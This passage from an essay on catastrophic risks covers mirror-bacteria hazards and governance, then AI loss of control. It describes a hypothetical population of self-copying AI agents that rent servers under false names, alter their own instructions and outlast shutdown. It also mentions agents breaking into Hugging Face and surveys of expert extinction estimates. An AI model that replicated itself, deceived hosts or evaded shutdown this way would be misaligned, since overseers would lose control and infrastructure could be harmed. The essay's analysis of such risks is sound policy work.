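In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, 38 researchers argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, though some of them had spent years hoping to do so (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They described two dangers, infection and ecological invasion, and traced both to the failure of mirror molecules to fit together with those of natural organisms.

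The immune system recognises bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. It also cuts up their proteins and displays the pieces to the cells that organise a longer-term defence. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or the lining of the gut, and a healthy immune system removes them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would get in just as easily and then keep multiplying. Since other animals and plants also detect microbes by molecular shape, one kind of mirror bacterium might infect a very wide range of species.

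Outside the body, viruses infect bacteria, single-celled predators eat them, and other microbes poison them with antibiotics. The viruses could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the predators and antibiotics might be useless against it. Animals could carry it from place to place, and its descendants would evolve as they spread. Even if people recovered from one outbreak, mirror bacteria living in soil or water could keep infecting them, their crops and their livestock.

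Adamala and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not predict this outcome and call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". Most of them began as sceptics. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the 300-page technical report behind the article uses the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. There is no mirror organism to study, so the evidence comes from separate mirror molecules and from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. It is fairly good evidence that some important defences would fail, but much weaker on what a whole organism would do in a forest or a lung.

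### Would it find enough to eat?

The mismatch that would protect a mirror bacterium would also deprive it of food, because most of the sugars and amino acids around it would have the wrong handedness. The British experts were therefore unsure how well it could grow inside a body.

Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness and many natural environments contain enough of them for common bacteria to grow. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that a mirror population might grow even on a poor diet if nothing ate it.

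Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a lake double every day, and that viruses and predators kill them equally fast, so their number stays the same. A mirror bacterium finds so little food that it doubles only every ten days, but no virus or predator kills it. If nothing else killed or removed its descendants, one cell would have about 100 billion of them after a year (2^36.5). But if sunlight, starvation and currents removed more than about 7 per cent of the mirror cells each day, the population would die out. So even slow-growing mirror bacteria could spread, but only if they multiplied faster than they were lost. Nobody has measured either rate for a mirror organism.

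### Would it make anyone ill?

Many bacteria cause disease with molecules that fit those of their host, such as proteins that let them enter its cells. Mirror versions of these molecules would not fit. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the geneticist George Church, who signed the warning, once thought that mirror organisms could not infect people.

The British experts considered this objection and left it open, since nobody knows whether evading immunity would make up for the loss of such weapons. They also saw that bacteria could cause harm without any weapons by growing unchecked in the body like a cancer, using up oxygen, nutrients and space. Even a small amount of growth might be harmful.

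This reply explains how a mirror bacterium could kill, but not how often it would. Adamala and colleagues recommend testing how the immune system reacts to individual mirror molecules, which can reduce the uncertainty without anyone making a mirror bacterium. Evidence that the immune system handles these molecules well would weaken the case for alarm.

### Is it too far off to matter?

Experts disagree by decades about when mirror bacteria could be made. The 2024 warning put the capability at least ten years away. Two of its signatories later wrote in Think Global Health that it could arrive in 10 to 30 years, while the British experts reported some consensus on "at least decades", though they could not rule out a breakthrough. Jonathan Jones, a plant scientist who signed the warning, said in The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* that the risks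 were "not imminent". Smith mentions cost estimates of $500 million to $1 billion.

The British experts therefore wanted preparations to be proportionate to the low current likelihood and the long time before the threat could arise. That makes sense for stockpiling medicines, but less so for deciding whether to build the organism. *Mirror Life*, from the American research institute RAND, argues that governments cannot wait for this technology to appear and then manage its harms, because the knowledge of how to reproduce it could spread quickly. A ban would also cause little disruption now, since BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to create mirror organisms.

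### What would people give up?

A ban that is too broad could prevent the development of useful medicines. The British experts noted that chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules in large quantities, and that mirror bacteria might one day produce them, as ordinary bacteria now produce insulin. They warned that stopping all research on mirror biology would also make the risks harder to manage.

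Adamala and colleagues do not ask for such a ban. They want work on separate mirror molecules, and most research on ordinary synthetic cells, to continue. The WHO thinks that improved chemistry could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine without mirror bacteria. That forecast could prove wrong for some drugs, but higher drug prices would be well worth accepting to avoid an organism that might spread irreversibly.

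Agreeing on where to stop is harder. An earlier limit gives more protection but also forbids more harmless work. The WHO reports that some scientists would stop short of making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, even though a ribosome can't reproduce by itself. The British experts suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA instead, and acknowledged that this could hamper its use for storing data.

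### Could people contain it?

Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical that does not exist in nature, so that it would starve if it escaped. Adamala and colleagues accept that several such dependencies would reduce the danger, but object that evolution or a mistake could defeat them, that laboratories with strict physical containment still have accidents, and that somebody else could make a version without the safeguards. Even a cautious laboratory that made a mirror bacterium would show less cautious ones that it was possible.

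The British experts thought that certain existing antibiotics would work against the bacterium if it escaped, and the WHO agrees that a few might. But both doubt that anyone could protect whole ecosystems, which would mean treating every insect, tree and patch of soil. Existing surveillance would probably miss the early spread, because its methods detect only molecules of the natural handedness.

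### What introduced species can tell us

Adamala and colleagues compare a mirror bacterium to an invasive species with few natural predators. People have moved thousands of species around the world, by accident and on purpose, so data are available for this comparison.

In 1996, the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed a "tens rule", under which roughly one in ten species that people introduce into the wild establishes a lasting population and roughly one in ten of those becomes a pest, or about 1 per cent of introductions. In 2005, Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer calculated much higher rates for vertebrates introduced between Europe and North America. About half became established, and about half of those spread widely. A 2023 assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity research, counted more than 37,000 established alien species and classed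 over 3,500 as harmful, a little under a tenth of the total, including 11 per cent of the microbes.

Most introductions therefore have little effect, but the risk grows with repeated introductions. If each escape had a 1 per cent chance of producing a pest, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one pest from 20 escapes would be about 18 per cent. A single successful introduction can also do severe damage. The fungus that causes chestnut blight reached the United States by accident around 1900, on ornamental trees imported for nurseries, and killed some three or four billion American chestnuts within about fifty years.

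The averages are a poor guide to mirror bacteria, though. Introduced species have long survived somewhere in the wild, while a laboratory organism may not have. Ecologists also seldom notice failed introductions, especially of microbes, so the recorded success rates are probably too high. But no introduced species has ever escaped so many of its natural enemies at once. The records justify doubt about any claim that a new organism will certainly spread, but they can't be used to estimate the probability for one so unlike the recorded species.

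### What a dangerous organism would need

Michael Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, is more optimistic about engineered life in general. Montague, a scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that an organism created by technology could cause a global catastrophe only if it had three properties:

- It must spread over large areas by itself, whether as an infection or as an invasive species.
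- It must be new to the people defending against it. They already have vaccines, tests and experience for a known disease such as smallpox.
- Its makers must have developed it as they would any other technology, through repeated rounds of designing, building, testing and learning.

Montague thinks these requirements conflict. An organism's spread depends mainly on its environment. For the virus that causes COVID-19, which has about 25 genes, that environment includes humans, who have about 27,000 genes and habits such as wearing masks. The more novel an organism is, the less its makers can know about how it will spread. They would have to test it in realistic conditions and retest it after every change, which would be slow, expensive and hard to hide. He concludes that an untested organism will usually fail to spread, that creating a catastrophic one by accident is "vanishingly unlikely",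 and that only a well-funded group intending harm could create one.

His estimate that the environment accounts for at least 99 per cent of an organism's spread is shaky. It rests on comparing the complexity of organisms with that of their surroundings, which does not measure what causes an epidemic. A few mutations made later variants of the COVID-19 virus spread much faster through the same human population. But he is right that success in the laboratory is little evidence of success in the wild, because laboratories remove predators, competitors and bad weather. This is a good reason not to fear the minimal cell, the xenobots or the AI-designed viruses.

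Mirror bacteria fit his model less well. He assumes that a spreading organism needs a finely balanced relationship with its host or surroundings, which designers can't get right on the first attempt. Adamala and colleagues argue that a mirror bacterium might not need adaptations to any particular host, because other organisms would fail to recognise it. This advantage would follow from its reversed molecules, so its makers would not have to design it separately.

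Montague also concludes too quickly that because such an organism would take deliberate development, it would also take bad intentions. The scientists who once hoped to make mirror cells would have developed them deliberately, with plenty of money and many rounds of testing, but any harm they caused would have been accidental.

One of his observations does count against the mirror-life warning. Organisms that need little from others, such as algae and lichens, tend to grow slowly or live in narrow niches because they must carry the genes to do everything. A mirror bacterium living on the few nutrients without handedness might have the same handicap, and would compete for them with natural microbes that can also eat other things. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether having fewer enemies would help a mirror bacterium more than having less food would hurt it, and argument alone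 cannot settle that.

### What governments and scientific bodies have decided

In 2019, the U.S. National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to design, build and safely use synthetic mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The U.S. government stopped funding such work in 2026.

Scientific bodies were the first to respond to the warning. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined it independently in 2025 and supported its main findings (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, according to The Biologist. In February 2026, the WHO wrote that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offered few foreseeable benefits. A month later, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before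 anyone could cross them.

This agreement is impressive, but not all of the opinions are independent. The WHO's account closely follows the 2024 warning, including its estimate of how much time is left. Smith's fund asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to hold the workshop recorded in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The German review deserves more weight than another restatement because its members set out to check the argument, although no organism exists on which anyone could test the conclusion.

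In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms. Federally funded researchers who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who don't can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

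The policy controls only federal money, so stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. It also generally allows scientists to design new biological agents on a computer, and restricts dangerous research only once they propose to make one. This protects a great deal of harmless modelling, but it leaves most design work without oversight. The government has promised to set up a group to monitor how AI is changing biology.

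American rules would not stop a laboratory in another country. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore recommends working openly with other scientific powers, above all China. An escaped bacterium would threaten its makers too, so rivals have a reason to cooperate that they lack with most weapons. In October 2026, The Straits Times was still calling for global rules and for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

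## The place of the idea among catastrophic risks, and how likely experts think it is

American research policy has a footnote on mirror bacteria. An escaped, multiplying population of AI agents would be harder to classify, because it could start in several ways that governments usually treat as separate problems.

People who study catastrophic risks from AI commonly divide them into four classes: misuse, accidents, races and loss of control. Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm. An accident can happen without such a person, when a system does something its makers did not intend. Races between states or companies, which Vold and Harris count as structural risks, lead each competitor to take risks it would refuse if its rivals refused them too. Loss of control is an outcome that any of the other three can lead to.

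### One escape, four classes

Suppose 5,000 copies of an AI agent are running on rented servers in a dozen countries. They pay the rent by doing small programming jobs under false names. When one copy starts another, it passes on any changes it has made to its own instructions.

The copies could have reached this point through crime. Perhaps a gang released the first few to steal cryptocurrency and told them to buy more computing whenever they could afford it. Arresting the gang would soon stop most criminal tools, because somebody has to pay for the servers, but these copies pay for their own and keep running while their owners are in prison. Copies that stop sending money to the gang also have more to spend on new servers, so they leave more descendants. Thinking of the copies as a species draws attention to how they persist and change, but it leaves out the gang and the server companies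 that never checked who was paying them.

An accident could have the same result. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that he meant to spread quietly around the early internet. It checked whether each machine already had a copy, but Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer to keep it out, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and the copies slowed perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet, almost to a halt. Engineers stopped the outbreak within days by closing the few security holes that every copy used, and a court later convicted Morris. If the 5,000 agents had escaped from a badly configured test, their maker could quickly repair the test, but this would not affect the copies already outside. Descent matters here because those copies may have changed in different ways, so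 that no single repair would stop them all.

In a race between companies, the agents could multiply without escaping. Each company might give its agents a bank account and permission to rent more computing power, because customers prefer agents that need little supervision. Every copy would then be legal and earn revenue for someone. Selection would still favour the agents that were hardest to do without, as in Hendrycks's story of the advertising company. But a regulator looking for escaped agents would find only agents working for paying customers, and calling them a "species" would draw attention away from the businesses that profit from them.

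Whatever its origin, the case counts as loss of control once nobody can readily shut the agents down. A population of agents has no leader to capture or bargain with, unlike the single powerful system with a plan that writers on this subject often imagine, and it can recover from heavy losses. If defenders removed 99 per cent of the 5,000 copies and the other 50 doubled every week, there would be 5,000 again in under seven weeks. People can also lose control without any reproduction, through one system that runs something vital or through the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

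The species framing is therefore most useful to people planning for the weeks after an escape and least useful to courts or legislatures deciding who should have prevented it.

### Normal technology, malware or weapon

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They treat progress in AI methods, the invention of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations change slowly and cannot tolerate unreliable systems where mistakes have serious consequences. That would give people time to learn to supervise the technology.

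Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual argument confuses intelligence with power. In their view, humans became powerful through technology and can use AI to become more powerful. They also argue that people can control an AI system without perfecting its goals. Engineers already restrict what programs can reach, monitor them and install automatic cut-offs. Nick Bostrom's thought experiment describes an AI that is told to make paper clips and turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system that took orders so literally would have failed at much smaller jobs before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

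Slow adoption protects well against systems that need an institution's permission to act, but less well against agents that break in, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a failure of ordinary security and that ordinary measures ended it. But OpenAI did not link its own agents to the attack until about a week after Hugging Face had cut them off, so its supervision of the systems it already had was far from adequate.

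A security engineer might call the 5,000 agents malware, for practical reasons. Defenders need to know which machines the program is on, how it got there and how it could get back in, and deciding whether it is alive won't help them. They also have decades of experience in isolating machines, cancelling stolen passwords and closing security holes. Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet fits this description. According to the L.A. Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, he meant a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that could do billions of dollars of damage. Such attacks might cut off electricity or water and kill people without threatening humanity's survival. Some experts told the reporters that a takeover of the entire internet was far-fetched, because the internet is so fragmented.

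Describing agents as malware is less accurate when they rent their servers and pay on time, because the servers' owners want them as customers. Security software also recognises much malware by its code, but an agent might rewrite its own code.

Other researchers worry mainly about human adversaries. This view requires the least speculation because a human attacker already has a motive, which is hard to establish for machines in the second species argument. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, though such work could also have helped improve vaccines. A 2025 RAND report on ways AI might cause extinction, described by the L.A. Times, included a bioweapon scenario in which people still directed the attack. The report concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear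 weapons because of safeguards in the command systems, but that this could change if those systems relied on AI.

Expert opinion leans mildly towards this view. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk they most feared would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, ahead of the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the leading choice was only about twice as popular as expected by chance.

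People who worry most about misuse can still take loss of control seriously. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews. Most of them saw the main dangers in how people use AI and in its effects on society, but 30 per cent also found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Misuse can also start an uncontrolled population, as the gang's agents show, because an attacker who releases something that reproduces may be unable to recall it.

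### Warnings and sceptics in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). This was his personal estimate, not Anthropic's, and he considered the risk from present models low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*).

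Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* lists the routes he mentioned, including chaos caused by persuasion, biological and computer viruses, and cyberattacks. Of these, only the viruses need to reproduce, and in his account an AI would design them as weapons. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

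Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that these arguments "don't really hold water". He called them science fiction that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking" and helps AI companies recruit. Recruitment may explain why companies talk so freely about extinction, but not why many researchers outside the leading companies also give it a substantial probability in surveys.

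Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Hubinger's estimate is hard to falsify. He also thought survival possible, so people still being here in 2036 would not prove him wrong. Claims about the steps leading to extinction are easier to test. Researchers can test whether a model can copy itself, and Amodei gave a period, roughly March to September 2027, by which a swarm might be able to seize the internet.

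Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily make a virus to wipe out humanity. He compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse. He says that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answers that a superintelligent AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it could create organisms in an automated laboratory. Both explain how an AI could get the laboratory work done, but Xing's objection is that even skilled workers keep failing at it, and neither answer removes the need for many rounds of testing.

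### What the surveys asked

A survey of many researchers is less open to the charge that only the most worried speak up. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers collected in December 2024. On its general question, respondents put the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Answers to the same question a year earlier had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

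Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and about a tenth replied. Three versions of the extinction question received 1,489 answers in total, of which 51 per cent gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. That is about 760 people, or just under 4 per cent of the addresses. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the 51 per cent figure would overstate concern among those who did not.

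Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. It also reports that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else.

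This makes it unlikely that a few campaigners produced the result, but it also means that many respondents were estimating something they had hardly thought about. In 2023, AI Impacts asked a randomly chosen group of respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, twice the figure for AI advances in general. The narrower risk is part of the general one and cannot be more likely, so the difference between 5 and 10 per cent should not carry much weight.

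How the question is asked matters even more. Portfolio mentions another survey, of over 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Both results can be true, since a researcher may accept that AI poses an existential risk and still worry more about something else.

Self-selected groups give much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before an event on the subject, gave an average of 50.5 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, published by the nonprofit Palisade Research. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to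 a coin toss. Palisade says its sample is not representative.

Estimates by famous individuals are hardest to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01 per cent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define "doom" differently. It lists Christiano at 46 per cent, which in his 2023 post was the probability that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. The same paper lists Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his estimate as 50 per cent. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50 per cent, but that he lowered it because other experts disagreed.

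### What the forecasters said

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) exchanged arguments for several months. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them how likely extinction or an unrecoverable collapse was. After weeks of discussion, neither the worried half nor the sceptical half had changed their views much.

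| Answers given | Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | Sceptical participants | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 2023 | Worried participants | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
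| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |

The sceptics and the worried participants gave closer estimates when asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Their median estimates were 30 and 40 per cent, respectively, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. So part of their disagreement was about how soon disaster would come and how severe it would be.

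Superforecasters have a good record on questions about the next year or two, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 their median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, while the specialists expected 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's newer panels suggest that superforecasters have adjusted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports answers from April and May 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Faster progress doesn't make extinction likely by itself, but forecasters gave the 0.38 per cent estimate when they expected slower progress.

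Readers can also misunderstand what a panel has forecast. One of the institute's questions asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. If every member were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the scenario, the average would still be 23 per cent, however likely they thought the scenario was.

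### An upper limit, not an estimate

None of these questions is about an artificial species. Someone who answers 10 per cent to the AI Impacts question may be thinking of a nuclear war started by faulty software, a dictator with obedient machines, or a single AI system that never copies itself. An AI lineage that wiped people out or permanently disempowered them is only one way the outcome in the question could happen. A consistent respondent would therefore give it a probability no higher than their total, and it could be almost any lower figure, including zero.

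Accepting a survey's estimate of the total chance of a catastrophe limits the probabilities one can consistently give to the four steps from reproduction to failure to stop the lineage. If the total is 10 per cent and the steps are equally likely, each can have a probability of at most about 56 per cent, because 0.56^4 is about 0.1. If the total is 0.38 per cent, the limit is about 25 per cent a step. A 26-fold difference in the totals can therefore come from much smaller disagreements about each step, although the two surveys also defined the outcome differently.

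This limit applies only to extinction and permanent disempowerment. The questions don't cover mirror bacteria, unless AI helped somebody to make them, or Boudry's permanent pest, an escaped lineage that does lasting damage without defeating anyone. Such a pest could be more likely than 10 per cent.

### Is this Pascal's wager?

Richards and colleagues object to treating extinction by AI as a global priority at all. They compare the argument for doing so to one made by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, that people should bet on God's existence because the stakes are infinite. They point out that people who really reasoned this way would all become monks. If importance is probability multiplied by harm, and the harm is infinite, then any probability above zero makes a danger infinitely important, and an absurd threat would rank level with a likely one.

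But we can take the danger seriously without assuming an infinite loss. In a world of about 8.3 billion people, a 10 per cent chance of extinction means 830 million deaths on average, and even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent means about 32 million, without counting future generations. Pascal's wager is troubling because it works even for tiny probabilities, whereas these are comparable to risks that people insure against.

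Richards and colleagues cite asteroids as an existential risk on which governments sensibly spend little. An asteroid large enough to cause a mass extinction hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance is about one in a million per century. NASA nevertheless spent over $300 million on a mission that knocked a small asteroid off course in 2022. The superforecasters' figure for AI is thousands of times higher than one in a million. However, the AI figures are based on judgement, unlike the asteroid estimate, which is based on craters and telescope surveys.

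Richards and colleagues also point out that most AI researchers don't want governments to outlaw the chips or bomb the data centres, and infer that these researchers must consider extinction a distant prospect. This inference looks weaker now. In the December 2024 survey, 34 per cent of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years, as many as preferred faster development. Researchers who take the risk seriously can also have reasons to keep working on AI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and told Palisade that he would leave if he did not think his work reduced it.

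In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania instead concludes from the same survey that the field "can't agree on anything", because a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. One of his readers replied that 2 per cent and 17 per cent call for much the same response, which is to reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds. Another suspected that some people who gave low estimates were assuming that governments will restrict AI. If so, using those estimates to argue against restrictions would be circular.

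The objection about attention still holds, because legislatures pass a limited number of laws and a large risk deserves money only if the money can reduce it. Richards and colleagues give the example of restricting open publication of AI models. This might hinder an autonomous AI that spread through networks, but it could also make monopolies harder to prevent and the models harder for outsiders to inspect. The conflict is sharper in the case of an artificial species, because open weights are the easiest for an escaped agent to copy.

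In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Among more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made them more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. This is reassuring about public opinion, but it doesn't show how regulators would divide their limited time.

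### Would replacement be a loss?

The survey questions are about whether people will be wiped out or disempowered, which most readers assume would be bad. Hans Moravec did not assume this, because he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), has defended a similar view since giving a talk on "AI succession" in 2023.

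Sutton argues that succession is inevitable. In his view, humanity has no common government or purpose that could prevent it, and researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level. He expects the most intelligent beings to gain the most resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose how to regard this, and may take pride in their successors as they would in their children. He also welcomes a change from living things, which reproduce without understanding how they work, to beings that their designers understand and can deliberately improve.

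The last step of the argument repeats the second species argument, so it needs the same evidence about what goals the machines would have. Some technologies can be stopped without a world government. For example, many of the scientists who could have tried to make mirror bacteria have agreed not to. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good or give us a reason to hasten it.

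The comparison with children overlooks why people are comfortable being succeeded by them. Parents usually choose to have children, raise them for years and keep their home while the children grow up. People who lost their land and income to machines within a decade would not have chosen that. The successors may also not be conscious, in which case they might fill the solar system with factories and laboratories without anyone there to enjoy it.

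Supporters of succession can reply that "humanity" need not mean *Homo sapiens*. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk counts any new moral agents that people give rise to as part of humanity. The philosopher Hilary Greaves would not be worried merely because our descendants had evolved into a different species. Sauchelli shows that whether an AI could be one of us depends on what a person is. If each of us is a human organism, no AI could be, and its survival would not be ours, but an AI with the right memories, character or plans might qualify if each of us is a mind. He thinks the difficulty is defining humanity in a way that includes our descendants but excludes dangerous machines.

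His example of acceptable descendants is a new species that understands our culture, speaks some of our languages and improves on our technology. He also requires their minds to be like ours in the ways that matter. This condition matters most, because language models already handle human languages and much of human culture. Uncontrolled selection would not protect that likeness, because it would preserve an interest in music or a concern for others only while these traits helped the lineage to spread, or at least did little to hinder it. Sutton hopes for successors that somebody designs with care, and his hopes don't extend to whatever is best at copying itself.

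## Treating it as a peacetime security risk

Governments can prepare for an escape without settling whether replacement would be a loss. But they have to decide which officials should prepare, and that usually depends on whether somebody means to do harm.

### Threats and risks

In *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, Rickli and Vllasi (2025) explain that security planners traditionally looked for threats, which they judged by what an actor, usually a state, could do and what it intended. A well-armed neighbour with friendly intentions was not much of a threat. Planners judge a risk, however, by how likely an event is and how much damage it would do, so a flood can be a serious risk even though nobody intends it. Rickli and Vllasi want governments to rely more on this approach, partly because new technologies create what the sociologist Ulrich Beck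 called "manufactured risks", dangers that people produce through their own inventions.

An artificial species fits neither approach well. If the 5,000 agents on rented servers disabled a hospital's computers, intelligence officers would look for a government or a gang behind the attack, but there might not be one. Threatening to retaliate would not deter the agents, though it might make their developer more careful. The agents would also differ from a flood, because a lineage can evolve ways around the defences against it. And planners can estimate the next flood from a century of river records, but they have no such records for escaped AI.

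Infectious disease is the closest familiar comparison, because germs adapt without intending to. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) classes a new pandemic as an acute risk, meaning a sudden event that needs an emergency response, and antibiotic resistance as a chronic risk, which does its damage over years. An AI lineage could be both if it broke out suddenly and then remained a pest for decades.

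### What "peacetime" means in law

Some governments have used "peacetime" to describe disasters not caused by an enemy. Britain's Civil Protection in Peacetime Act of 1986 let local councils use their civil defence resources for emergencies unrelated to foreign attack. Swedish law also gives municipalities duties for "extraordinary events in peacetime".

Recent British documents divide dangers by intention instead. The UK government's July 2026 progress report on its resilience plan distinguishes "non-malicious risks", such as accidents, from "malicious threats". The guide to the risk register also describes "sub-threshold" threats, hostile acts by states that stop short of war, such as sabotaging undersea cables. An accidental escape of the agents would be a peacetime emergency in the older sense but not a sub-threshold threat, because no state would have released them deliberately.

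The British government can use emergency powers without identifying an enemy. The Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which replaced the 1986 law, covers any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by cutting off energy, money or communications. Ministers can then make temporary regulations, which may allow officials to confiscate property. They could probably use this power to take over a British data centre running escaped agents, but not one in another country.

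### Loss of control in official registers

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its National Security Risk Assessment. It came out on 14 July, the day after Hugging Face cut off the agents that had attacked it and six days before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. The register covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. The accompanying guide classes AI as a chronic risk, which the government assesses by a separate method. The guide's more detailed discussion of AI mainly treats it as a tool that makes cyberattacks faster and easier for people to launch.

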